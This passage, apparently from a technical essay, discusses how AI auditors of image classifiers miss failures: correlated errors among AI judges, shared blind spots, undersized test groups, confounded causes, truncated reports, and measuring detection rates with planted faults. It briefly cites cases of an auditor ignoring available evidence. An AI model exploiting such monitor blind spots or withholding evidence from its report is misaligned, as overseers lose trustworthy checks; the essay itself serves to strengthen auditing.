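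| Correlation between misses | Both miss | At least one finds | Gain from the second auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 24 points |
| 0.39 | 25% | 75% | 15 points |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | None |

The middle row uses the average correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

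effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and two are worth 1.4. However many similar judges a company adds, the total never exceeds 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though people also disagreed about many items in this dataset.

Choosing auditors from different model families seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (9.8%). A different way of reading the activity reversed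 this small advantage. The models' individual accuracy mattered more than their family.

Some evidence supports using varied auditors. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual tasks, including some that require following a path through an image. The best model solved only nine, and the models mostly succeeded on different tasks. With so few successes, the result is weak evidence about models that can do most of a task.

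Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. An auditor judges a claim and its opposite separately, such as "the target makes more errors on inked moles" and "the target does not make more errors on inked moles". If two auditors both accept both claims, they share an error. The check can't detect the more dangerous case in which both auditors accept the false claim and reject the true one.

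An audit can also miss a failure because the target and its auditor fail to detect the same differences between images. If the target can't distinguish two kinds of lesion and the auditor uses the same image network, the auditor won't find anything that separates the target's errors from its successes. In that case, a different kind of evidence may help more than another model. For example, a person can look at the images, or a program can measure their brightness and sharpness directly.

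### Small groups and tangled causes

An auditor may tag every picture correctly and still have too few to be sure of a pattern. Suppose a target misclassifies 40% of inked photographs and 10% of the rest. If the auditor tests 500 concepts with a Bonferroni limit of 0.01%, it needs at least 7 errors in a group of 10 inked photographs to report the ink, and it will see that many only about 5% of the time. In a group of 30, it needs at least 11 errors and will see that many about 71% of the time. A report that lists no failures should therefore name the concepts that had too few pictures for a proper test.

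An audit can also miss a failure when a concept increases one kind of error and reduces another. Suppose ink makes a classifier more likely to answer "melanoma". Without ink, it misclassifies 10 of 100 benign moles and 30 of 100 melanomas. With ink, it misclassifies 30 benign moles and 10 melanomas. The overall error rate is 20% in both cases, so the auditor has to count false alarms and missed melanomas separately to see the effect of ink. Csurka and colleagues saw a related problem with ImageNet pictures. When a group included both objects that the target had wrongly assigned to a class and objects it had wrongly left out, all versions of their method had difficulty finding the reason.

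An audit can also miss a cause of failure when the comparison group shares it. Darkness was a real cause of failure on street scenes in poor conditions, but the versions of their method that contrast difficult groups with easy ones did not return "taken at night" because the easy groups also contained night scenes. When the team formed the groups by measured accuracy instead of the target's confidence, these versions found the night scenes but no longer found some other causes, such as motion blur.

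When either of two features is enough to affect the target, an auditor may miss one or both, as SAIA usually did. An auditor who finds that ink causes errors should therefore set the inked photographs aside and repeat the whole search on the rest, because a weaker cause, such as rulers, may stand out only then.

### Evidence that never reaches the report

An auditor can have good evidence in front of it and not use it, as happened in *AuditBench* and in METR's altered-clock case.

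A limit on the length of a report can also exclude real findings. Csurka and colleagues allowed three sentences for each difficult group. When they replaced a hand-written list of 148 sentences with 1,016 from a language model, many of the new sentences were near-synonyms, such as "mesmerizing moonlight" and "spellbound starlight" for pictures taken at night. The method could still return only three sentences per group, so its output covered a much smaller share of the valid descriptions on the list. An auditor should merge synonyms before shortening the report, because otherwise repeated versions of one finding may crowd out others.

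It also helps to keep the agent's working notes. If the notes cover every suspicion, how the agent tested it and why the agent dropped it, a person or a second model can look for leads that the agent abandoned too early. The report should include any suspicions the agent never tested and label them as untested.

### What makes a clean result informative

The value of a clean result depends on how likely the audit was to find a fault. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a classifier relies on some shortcut, and the audit never raises false alarms. If the audit detects 40% of such shortcuts, a clean result lowers the developer's estimate to about 20%. If it detects 80%, the estimate falls to about 8%.

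The developer can estimate the detection rate by planting faults of the suspected kind in copies of the target and running the same audit on them. To test for shortcuts in a melanoma classifier, the developer might train 20 copies, each on images with a different artefact added mostly to the melanomas. The audit should also include copies with no planted fault, because otherwise an auditor that always reports a shortcut would get a perfect score. The auditor should not know which copies are which. If it finds 16 of the 20 faults, its detection rate is about 80%, but with so few trials the true rate could be from 56% to 94%. Even if it finds all 20, it could still be missing up to about 14% of such faults.

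An audit may detect natural faults at a much lower rate than planted ones. A person who plants a fault has usually put it into words first and made sure that the test set contains enough examples, so the first two probabilities in the chain are close to 1. With the numbers from the start of this section, the audit would find 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of planted faults but only 40% of natural ones. Planted faults also tend to be stronger than natural ones.

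A developer can make the test more realistic by having someone who hasn't seen the auditor's list of concepts choose the faults. Some faults should be weak, some should require two features at once, and each should be about as rare in the test set as it would be in practice. Faults that users found in earlier versions of the model are especially useful, because nobody designed them to be easy to describe. The detection rate still applies only to the kinds of fault included in the test.

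The report should give this rate together with the concepts, data and access the auditor had. For the melanoma classifier, it might state that the auditor saw only the classifier's outputs and tested 400 concepts on 6,000 photographs from two clinics, with fewer than 30 photographs for each of 90 concepts. It might also state that the auditor found 16 of 20 planted shortcuts and raised a false alarm on one of ten sound copies. A third clinic with a different camera could then see that the audit didn't cover its photographs.
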